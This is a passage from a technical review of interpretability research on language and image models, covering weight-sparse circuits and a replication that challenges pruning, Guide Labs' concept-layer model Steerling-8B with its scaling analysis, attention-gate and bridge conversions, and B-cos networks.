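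This explanation covers nearly the whole mechanism, including both how the model finds the right place in the text and what it copies. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, didn't explain why attention selected a particular word. The main components have only 41 edges to the whole network, 9 of which belong to this circuit, so it might be possible to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Across all of the training data, some of the circuit's nodes responded to exactly one concept, but others didn't.

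A second circuit, which chooses between one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a nested list, allowed a stronger test. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The unpruned model did fail on these lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made it close a simple list twice. Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too, which suggests that they use a related method.

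Explanations were less complete for more complicated tasks. The channels in the list circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the full mechanism involves further components with another 1,217 edges. For tracking the type of a variable, the team could describe only the main steps. Concepts in the larger circuits were often still spread over several nodes that also served other functions.

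### Circuits created by pruning

In February 2026, a replication raised doubts about whether pruning finds the circuits a model actually uses. The replication used weight-sparse and dense models trained on short, simple stories and tested on three language tasks. The main result mostly held. At the same task loss, sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. Many of the circuits also looked interpretable.

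One test then replaced a sensible task with a meaningless one. In the sensible task, the model read a phrase such as "when Rita" followed by an action, and had to continue with "she" after a female name or "he" after a male one. In the meaningless one, it had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Training gives a model no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the sensible task.

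Pruning can produce such a result because removing parts of a network changes what the remaining parts do. Suppose three nodes contribute +3, −3 and +0.1 to the score for "is" after a male name. In the full model they add up to 0.1, which has almost no effect. If the procedure removes the second node, the score rises to 3.1 and the model appears to have a circuit for predicting "is". The first node does contribute +3, but the full model never behaves this way because the second node cancels it.

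The replication also tested whether circuits generalise as the model does. The task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender.

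The full model chose the right pronoun 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it was mostly using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, which means they used the wrong method. Anyone studying one of these small, readable circuits would have drawn a false conclusion about the full model.

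Individual nodes also changed roles. A node in one pruned circuit distinguished questions from statements, but its activation in the full model did not. Another circuit predicted pronouns without the attention pattern that the full model used to find the name.

Normalisation, which also complicated the SoLU results, may cause part of the problem. Pruning removes many contributions and so shrinks the activations, which the final normalisation step scales back up. A few nodes that had little influence in the full model can then determine the answer. When the replication held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. This made them generalise more like the full model in one network, but less like it in another.

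These findings are evidence against the pruning procedure, which searches for any small set of nodes with a low task loss, whether or not the full model computes its answer that way. They don't show that weight-sparse training fails, because the search doesn't change the trained weights, and a better method might find accurate circuits in them. With that method, sparse models might still have smaller circuits than dense ones, but the difference might not be 16-fold.

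The replication doesn't refute the circuits OpenAI described, either. It set pruned nodes to zero instead of their average activation. This gave smaller circuits, but its author later suspected that averages would have been more accurate. OpenAI's team also checked its three best-known circuits by hand, and the failure on long lists occurred in the full model. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits didn't meet a stricter standard, under which researchers should be able to replace any irrelevant activation with its value from another text without changing the result.

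Having few weights does not necessarily make a network's computation simple. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. OpenAI's models were instead trained under a sparsity constraint, so the result may not apply to them.

### Reading individual weights

Researchers can avoid the search for circuits by studying one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters, on any text and without choosing a task first. Their procedure has three steps:

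1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change.
2. Show the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't.

For a good rule, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should repair nearly all of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else should repair almost none. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 9 units, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 2 units, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight passes if its score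 is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The table gives the share of non-zero MLP weights that passed. The test in the last column is the strictest because it uses ten new text samples and counts only weights that passed reliably.

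| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The 2026 ICML conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates for one new sample of 17 to 35 per cent in sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent in dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the rates but increases the relative difference between sparse and dense models. In the two story models, which share an architecture, the difference is more than sixfold.

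This is better evidence for weight-sparse training than the size of pruned circuits, because each test changes a single weight and leaves the rest of the model in place. Pruning searches over large sets of nodes, which gives it far more ways to reach the target result. Weights in sparse models tend to have larger effects, which makes their roles easier to detect, but the sparse models still did better when the weights compared had effects of similar size.

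A neuron's weights can also show distinctions that its label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers and could naturally be labelled "detects digits", but the rules encoded in its nine non-zero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

Even so, between 85 and 90 per cent of the non-zero weights in the sparse models failed the strict test. Some may have roles that the rules can't express, since most rules depend on a single token and none depended on tracking something over a longer passage. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule predicts only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it doesn't explain what the weight computes, so researchers would still have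 to work out how thousands of these small effects combine.

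## Scaling experiments: language models with a built-in concept layer

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs provide the most extensive evidence on how building named concepts into language models affects performance as the models grow. They trained models of many sizes with and without a concept layer, then used the design in the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of model size. The loss showed no sign of growing across the small models they compared, but nobody has measured it at 8 billion parameters.

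### How the layer divides a prediction

At each position in a text, the last block of an ordinary transformer produces a list of activations called the hidden state, h. The output layer multiplies h by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y. The result is that token's score, and a higher score makes the token more probable. Guide Labs' concept layer comes just before this step and writes the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

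h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each concept has a learned direction and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the directions weighted by their activations. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

Scores are weighted sums, so each part's contribution can be calculated separately. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2) and the weights for the word "goal" are (1, 0.5), which gives a score of 4:

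| Part | Activation | Direction | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Known concept "Spain" | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.50 |
| Total | | | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

If an operator sets "football" to zero and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score falls by exactly 2.25. The residual has to keep its old value, because recalculating it would add the 2.25 back.

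The residual makes the sum equal h exactly, whether or not the concepts are right, as the error terms do in circuit tracing. The output layer therefore receives h itself, so the concept layer doesn't limit what the finished model can predict. In this respect the design is closer to Koh and colleagues' ordinary network that also predicts concepts than to their strict bottleneck, which is a reason to expect a small loss in performance.

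Each concept has its own slot in the layer, but in the hidden state the directions for the 33,732 known concepts share 4,096 dimensions. The directions for the 101,196 unknown concepts share only 256, because the designers build them from two small matrices to save memory. The layer removes the need to search for the directions, but they still overlap, even though Madsen and colleagues write that it "sidesteps superposition by construction".

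The layer also comes after all 32 transformer blocks. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the blocks detected that the text was about football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Labelling the training data

To build the list of concepts, the team had a 24-billion-parameter language model tag 44 million passages with short phrases. They sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The team then trained a smaller model to assign the final labels and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

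Nearly all the labels describe what a passage is about. About 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment. The list is therefore less suited to describing operations such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

Using models as annotators replaced most of the human labour with computation. The annotator has 0.6 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2 per cent of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. The labels are imperfect. Another language model rated their relevance at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage).

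Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs), presented by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues in 2025, use much narrower lists of concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, ChatGPT supplied the concepts for particular datasets of reviews and news articles. For the news collection AGNews, they were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. A short list may contain nearly everything needed to sort articles into a few categories, so a bottleneck need not lose much information. Predicting the next word of any text depends on far more information, which is why Guide Labs needed a large library, unknown concepts and a residual. A good result for CB-LLMs on classification would therefore be weak evidence of how much performance a general language model loses with a concept layer.

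### Four losses and a start with true labels

Training combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures errors in predicting tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations of known concepts with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, which shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalises correlations between the known and unknown parts.

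Labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss can't check each token. It uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where each k is the concept's activation at one token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. A single strong activation is enough to satisfy the label.

The predicted concepts are unreliable early in training, and the language-modelling loss could cause leakage, so the team first calculates k̂ from the true labels and then gradually mixes in the model's own predictions. For Steerling-8B, the share of true labels fell to one half during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and to zero during mid-training on a further 150 billion tokens.

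In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing out the true labels completely during pretraining didn't change performance. But the final score for how well the concepts matched their names was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the labels stayed. As in the study of pain in sheep, the units lost much of their meaning without any effect on performance.

### The scaling experiment

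Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, both with and without the concept layer. All the models used the same web text and optimiser settings. Without the layer, they ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters.

Each family had four compute budgets. For each budget, the team compared four to six model sizes, since a small model can process many tokens for the same computation that a large model spends on a few. Very small and very large models both do worse than those in between, so the team fitted a U-shaped curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best loss for that budget. They then fitted two formulas across the budgets,

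best loss = a × Cᵖ and best size = b × C^q,

where C is the amount of computation. A more negative p means that loss falls faster as computation grows. A separate fit estimated the floor that loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent p | Size exponent q | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
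| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The listed computation budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models (6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations) and a factor of 31 for the models with concepts (10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰). This is less than the three orders of magnitude stated in the paper.

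### A fixed, shrinking or growing penalty

In both pairs, loss fell faster with scale in the models with the concept layer than in the ordinary models, and the intervals for the loss exponents don't overlap. According to the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in computation improves the concept models' loss relative to the ordinary models' by about 2 per cent for autoregressive models and 4 per cent for diffusion models. The layer's penalty therefore shrinks with scale, and if this continued, models with the layer would eventually have lower loss.

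Madsen and colleagues don't expect it to continue. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so it takes up most of a small model and little of a large one:

| Model without the layer | Layer's share of all parameters |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% |
| 85 million | 55% |
| 800 million | 18% |
| 3 billion | 7% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% |

By the paper's formula, the layer nearly triples the computation per token in the smallest model but adds only about 3.5 per cent in Steerling-8B. Much of the smallest concept models' computation therefore goes to the layer, which raises their loss and makes the family's improvement with scale look steeper than it otherwise would. The exponents mostly reflect this shrinking overhead, and they can't show whether a large model would still perform worse for other reasons.

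The overhead also shrinks only if the list of concepts stays the same length, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. With one million known concepts, an 8-billion-parameter model of this shape would need about another 8 billion parameters for the detectors and directions.

The estimated floors are even less informative. They are about 0.7 nats lower with the concept layer for both kinds of model, even though all four families learned from the same text and a concept layer can't reduce the uncertainty inherent in that text. With only four budgets and such wide intervals, the fit probably can't separate the floor from the slope.

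The size exponents also depend on the stage of training. For diffusion models with the concept layer, the exponent was 0.574 before the last phase of training and 0.686 after it. In that phase, the learning rate falls to zero and the model stops using true labels. The change of 0.11 is twice the difference between diffusion models with and without the layer.

Exponents describe how fast a curve falls, not its height, so they don't give the penalty at any particular compute budget. Madsen and colleagues plot the loss curves but don't report the gap between them as a number. Even a small gap can take a lot of extra computation to close. With a loss exponent of −0.06, a model whose loss is 1 per cent higher needs about 18 per cent more computation to catch up, and one whose loss is 5 per cent higher needs more than twice as much.

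*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared models with and without an earlier form of the layer, which had no residual, at three sizes. It reported a "modest constant penalty" at equal computation, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without the layer. However, the later paper warns that at about a billion parameters, ordinary benchmark accuracy is often too close to guessing to distinguish between designs, so loss is the more sensitive measure.

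### The forecast for Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, nearly 250 times the largest budget in the scaling experiment. Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61 nats, but the actual loss was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12 per cent higher than predicted.

The simple formula, which has no floor, predicted a loss of about 2.25. It implies a loss of about 3.34 at the largest experimental budget. To fall from 3.34 to 2.72, loss must have followed an average exponent of about −0.037, half as steep as the fitted −0.072. The rapid improvement among small concept models therefore didn't continue. This doesn't show that the penalty grew, because ordinary models would also improve more slowly as they approached their floor.

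The forecast compares a model with the layer to smaller models that also have it. Measuring the layer's performance penalty at this size would require a matched baseline without the layer. Guide Labs hasn't published one, and pretraining alone would take roughly another 160,000 A100 GPU-hours.

Steerling-8B also had problems that small experiments hadn't revealed. The team had chosen a schedule that masked more of the text as training went on, because it looked slightly better in a small model. In the full run, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak once more than half of the text was masked. The known and unknown concepts also began to overlap more in the last third of pretraining. Mid-training with a different schedule more than reversed the MMLU drop and reduced the overlap.

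### Comparison with other developers' models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks after mid-training, about 6 percentage points (11 per cent in relative terms) below the 57.8 average of the six open models in the comparison. It scored higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but well below LLaMA3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3).

The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4 per cent, a relative gap of about 26 per cent.

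These models all used far more computation than Steerling-8B, so the gaps in scores don't measure the concept layer's effect on performance. The masking schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, both of which Madsen and colleagues identify as mistakes, may also have lowered Steerling-8B's scores. The comparison does show that a model with this kind of layer can be useful at 8 billion parameters.

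### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts with a quantity they call concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is that part's total contribution to a token's score, ignoring its sign. In the "goal" example, this is (2.75 + 0.75)/4, or 0.875. Steerling-8B's average after mid-training was almost the same, at 0.876.

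This figure counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so the known concepts may explain much less than 88 per cent of its predictions. If the known concepts had contributed 0.5 to the score and the unknown ones 3, the result would still be 0.875, but the known concepts would explain only an eighth of the score. The measure also ignores signs, which can make the residual look unimportant. If the known part adds 10, the unknown part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 0.95, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

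People or models still have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, much as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs named them from the words they promote most strongly. Some represented British spelling, words for "you" in six languages, or broken characters, but many others were less clear. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, most unknown concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones.

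Removing the residual would force every prediction through the two sets of concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual. Its loss was higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. They therefore kept the residual. As with concept bottlenecks for images, the model performed better with a channel that the concepts don't explain.

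The result seems to conflict with the 2025 account, in which models without a residual nearly matched ordinary ones. The later decision to confine the unknown concepts to 256 dimensions may explain the difference, since it leaves them less able to replace the residual. In a separate test, this restriction lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, reports a more favourable test, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training had partly prepared the model for this by randomly switching off part of the residual. The test shows that the known and unknown concepts together provide most of what those benchmarks require, but not how the model would perform with the known concepts alone.

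### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that models with the concept layer become more interpretable as they grow. They measured concept contribution, concept detection accuracy, the separation of known from unknown concepts, and how well concepts matched their names. All four improved with more computation, for both autoregressive and diffusion models.

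Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the effects of model size and training data separately. Larger models detected concepts more accurately and were better at separating known concepts from unknown ones, while more training data mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best result on all four of the paper's measures at once.

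Steerling-8B's concept loss was 0.002, but a model that ignored the text could achieve about the same loss. The annotator assigns only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage, so giving every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also produce a loss of about 0.002. A better measure of concept detection is the detection score used in *AxBench*, which Guide Labs puts at 0.962 for Steerling-8B.

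Separation is measured by the overlap between known and unknown concepts, so lower values are better. A formula based only on computation predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was 1.55. The formula that treats size and data separately fitted the small models more closely, but it predicted 0.62 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was two and a half times as high. After instruction tuning, the overlap rose to 2.86, while concept contribution and the match with names improved slightly.

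### Whether the concepts drive the output

In *simulus shortform*, the forum user simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post on *Steerling-8B* calls this training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it.

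Changing a known concept's activation in the layer changes the token scores by a known amount, so the objection fails in its narrowest sense. But the concept may still leak information, or only reflect an outcome that earlier blocks have already determined. Madsen and colleagues use true labels in training to limit leakage, but they don't report measuring it directly. One way to test for it would be to retrain with shuffled labels, as researchers have done with image classifiers.

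Steering gives some evidence about the earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues adapted the *AxBench* steering test, adding each concept's direction to the hidden state in the later transformer blocks. They graded the output only for concept and quality, averaged each grade over 72 concepts, and took the harmonic mean of the two averages as the combined score.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
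|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active in the layer, however strongly the team steered. The earlier blocks couldn't use as input the directions that the layer uses to produce output for those concepts. Giving a concept its own slot at the end of a network therefore doesn't guarantee control over it elsewhere.

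The team then injected concept directions during short phases of mid-training and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and favouring associated words. In a controlled comparison using 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results roughly unchanged. This is good evidence that developers can add concept controls with little loss in benchmark performance. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts when nobody is steering it, since the training directly rewarded its response to the injected directions.

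The human study tested whether the concept names mean anything to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, wrote their own names for the concepts and rated how recognisable each concept was. They found a clear concept in 55 per cent of cases, a borderline one in 27 per cent and none in 17 per cent.

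In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, names from Guide Labs' library averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The library's names are therefore at least as good as names people write from the same evidence, although some of the underlying concepts are unclear.

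But the participants judged words from labelled training text, not Steerling-8B's activations. To check the model itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the words that the concept promotes in Steerling-8B's output. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the words are off-topic and 4 means most of them fit.

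## Conversion experiments: retraining a finished network into a readable one

Guide Labs built a concept layer into Steerling-8B from the start of training. A developer who already has a good model can convert it by training the existing weights further under a constraint. This reuses the original pretraining, so it usually takes much less compute than starting again. But because the weights change, the converted model may perform worse than the original, and an explanation of the converted model may not be true of the original.

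### Gates on attention

Draye and colleagues convert only the attention step of a transformer. In ordinary attention, the product of a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ determines what share of position j's value vⱼ reaches position i. The shares add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so anyone tracing the computation has to consider every earlier position.

The conversion puts a gate on each of these connections, or edges. The gate opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ turns any number into a probability, and a closed gate sets that edge's share to zero. If three positions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate opens, position i receives just 0.7v₁. The gates reuse the model's queries and keys, so the pretrained weights need no changes.

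Training reduces the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) over all edges, while holding the prediction loss at or below a ceiling τ. A multiplier λ combines the two aims in one quantity:

(expected number of open gates) + λ(loss − τ).

Training adjusts the weights to lower this quantity and adjusts λ to raise it. λ grows when the loss is above the ceiling, which makes training concentrate on prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which lets training close more gates. The researchers therefore choose how much loss to accept, and training makes the model as sparse as it can within that limit. When the loss of the language model OLMo-7B spiked after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates dropped automatically until the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also added a term that penalises differences between the new model's predictions and the original's.

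### Performance after conversion

Both converted models use less than half a per cent of their attention edges:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Active edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before conversion (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss ceiling (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Rise in perplexity at the ceiling | 2% | 4% |
| Training sequence (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original context window (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 |

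Conversion made OLMo slightly worse, although the abstract describes the method as working "without sacrificing performance". The 0.04 nats amount to a 4 per cent rise in perplexity. With the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.06 used earlier, the increases in loss are equivalent to training OLMo with about 75 per cent of its original compute and GPT-2 with about 91 per cent. A tighter ceiling would have preserved more performance, but training would have taken longer. The converted OLMo stayed close to the original on a selection of standard benchmarks.

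The edges were pruned using short training sequences, about 50 words long for GPT-2, so the result may not hold for longer texts. Sequence length also determines how many edges each percentage represents. A sequence of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 possible edges per attention head, because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. For GPT-2, 0.22 per cent is about 5 edges per head in a 64-token passage. For OLMo, 0.44 per cent is about 580 edges per head, or slightly more than one for each position.

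Draye and colleagues ran a preliminary test on longer texts with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a window of 8,192 tokens. They trained one copy with gates and another without them on the same 5 billion tokens, a control that the main experiments lack. The gated copy used about 0.4 per cent of its edges. It scored 0.919 at finding a fact hidden in a long text and 0.922 at retrieving a passkey, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for the ungated copy. Both tasks require finding only a single item in the text, so they may need unusually few edges, and summarising a long document would be a harder test.

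### Smaller circuits

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers ran each model on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which requires a number above 63, and the second replaced 1363 with 1301. The researchers copied each component's activations from the second run into the first to measure how much that component contributed to the model's preference for a correct answer. They then added components to the circuit in order of importance until it preserved 90 per cent of that preference.

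On a task that involves copying a letter from earlier in the text, the converted GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. Across the other tasks and both models, conversion reduced the number of heads by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and edges by a factor of 5.4 to 97. The "up to 100×" in the abstract describes the largest reduction in edges.

Conversion also helped explain why attention selects a particular word, which circuit-tracing graphs don't show. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and gave both models the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small" in the converted model, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads left, the researchers could also trace what determined the keys and queries, and found that features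 for "opposite" and "large" mostly determined the keys. Computing each graph took minutes instead of hours.

However, the penalty applies only to attention. Nothing in the conversion encourages the network to represent each concept in its own neurons, so the researchers still needed transcoder features to identify what information the edges carried.

### Whether a converted model explains the original

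Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention edges, and both learned to add correctly. The penalised network first looks up the digits to be added, then the carry if there is one. The other network spreads the same information over all the positions, so the penalised network's procedure does not describe how the other one adds.

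The converted GPT-2 also differs internally from the original. On two tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both models. The paper gives no chance level for this comparison, but two random sets of 30 heads from GPT-2's 144 would have about 20 per cent in common. Only 5 to 10 per cent of a converted head's edges were among the strongest edges of the same head in the original, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. The original's later layers direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, but the converted model almost stops doing this from the sixth layer on.

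Draye and colleagues expected these differences, since they aim to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. If a developer releases the converted model, its circuits explain the model that people use, and the low overlap doesn't matter. If the original stays in service, a circuit found in the converted copy is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers can test it by intervening on the original. But the absence of a dangerous mechanism from the copy doesn't show that the original lacks it, since conversion may have removed or rerouted it. The penalty for differing predictions doesn't solve this problem, because it compares only the models' outputs.

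### Bridges to a frozen model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to tie the readable model to the original more closely. They left a dense model frozen and trained a separate weight-sparse model to follow its computation layer by layer. Before each attention and MLP block, a "bridge" translates between the two models' activations, with an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder from sparse to dense. Besides the usual prediction loss, training uses three others:

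- A translation loss compares the translated activations with the real ones, in both directions.
- A dense-to-sparse loss starts a text in the dense model, switches to the sparse model at some block, and compares the final prediction with the dense model's own.
- A sparse-to-dense loss does the same with the order reversed.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, and choosing the dense or sparse version of each gives 256 possible mixtures. The team trained only on mixtures with a single switch, to keep the number manageable.

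A bridge lets a researcher change one readable unit in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel is 2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one. Switching from double to single quotes changes the channel by −4. If the decoder's weights for that channel are (0.5, −0.25), the researcher adds −4 × (0.5, −0.25) = (−2, 1) to the dense model's activations.

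The team demonstrated this on two tasks in a four-layer dense model. In the first, the model read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Changing the sparse channel for the type of mark made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, the model had to put a new line after "return True" but a colon after "while True". One sparse channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". Setting that channel to its "while" value after "return True" made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker than in the first task.

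These results show that some readable units in the sparse model correspond to directions that control the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes those directions in the same steps. The losses reward any activations that the other model can use, whatever circuit produced them. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand, call the work preliminary, and don't measure how much of the dense model's computation the sparse one explains.

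Bridges leave the dense model's performance unchanged, so their drawbacks are the computation they require and errors in the explanation. Weight-sparse models take so much computation to train and run that Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important set of texts, such as examples of deception or refusal.

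Another option is to derive the sparse weights directly from the original ones. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two mostly zero matrices, chosen to reproduce the layer's outputs on a small sample of text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few inputs and outputs. In tests on single matrices, this took less than 1 per cent of the data that transcoders and other trained replacements needed to reach the same loss. These tests included a model with 27 billion parameters.

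When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2, the small errors from each replacement added up, so they retrained the non-zero values to predict the next token. That objective does not reward agreement with the original model, so the full replacement is partly a new model and has the same problem as the converted GPT-2.

### Converting image classifiers

B-cos networks make a different kind of explanation exact. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights w. A B-cos layer also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine between them:

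output = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1).

With B = 1 this is an ordinary layer. With B = 2, an input that points the same way as the weights still produces the ordinary layer's full output, but one with a cosine of 0.1 produces only a tenth of it. The weights therefore have to resemble patterns in the input to produce strong outputs. If the network has no offsets, its calculation for any one image is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels. A picture of the weights in that sum shows which parts of the image contributed to the answer, but not which concepts the network used or which units represent them.

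In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted 12 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They rewrote each network in an equivalent form with B = 1, then set B to 2, removed the offsets and trained for 90 more passes over the data. The table shows seven of them. The last column compares how quickly conversion and training from scratch reached the from-scratch network's accuracy.

| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
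|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1× |
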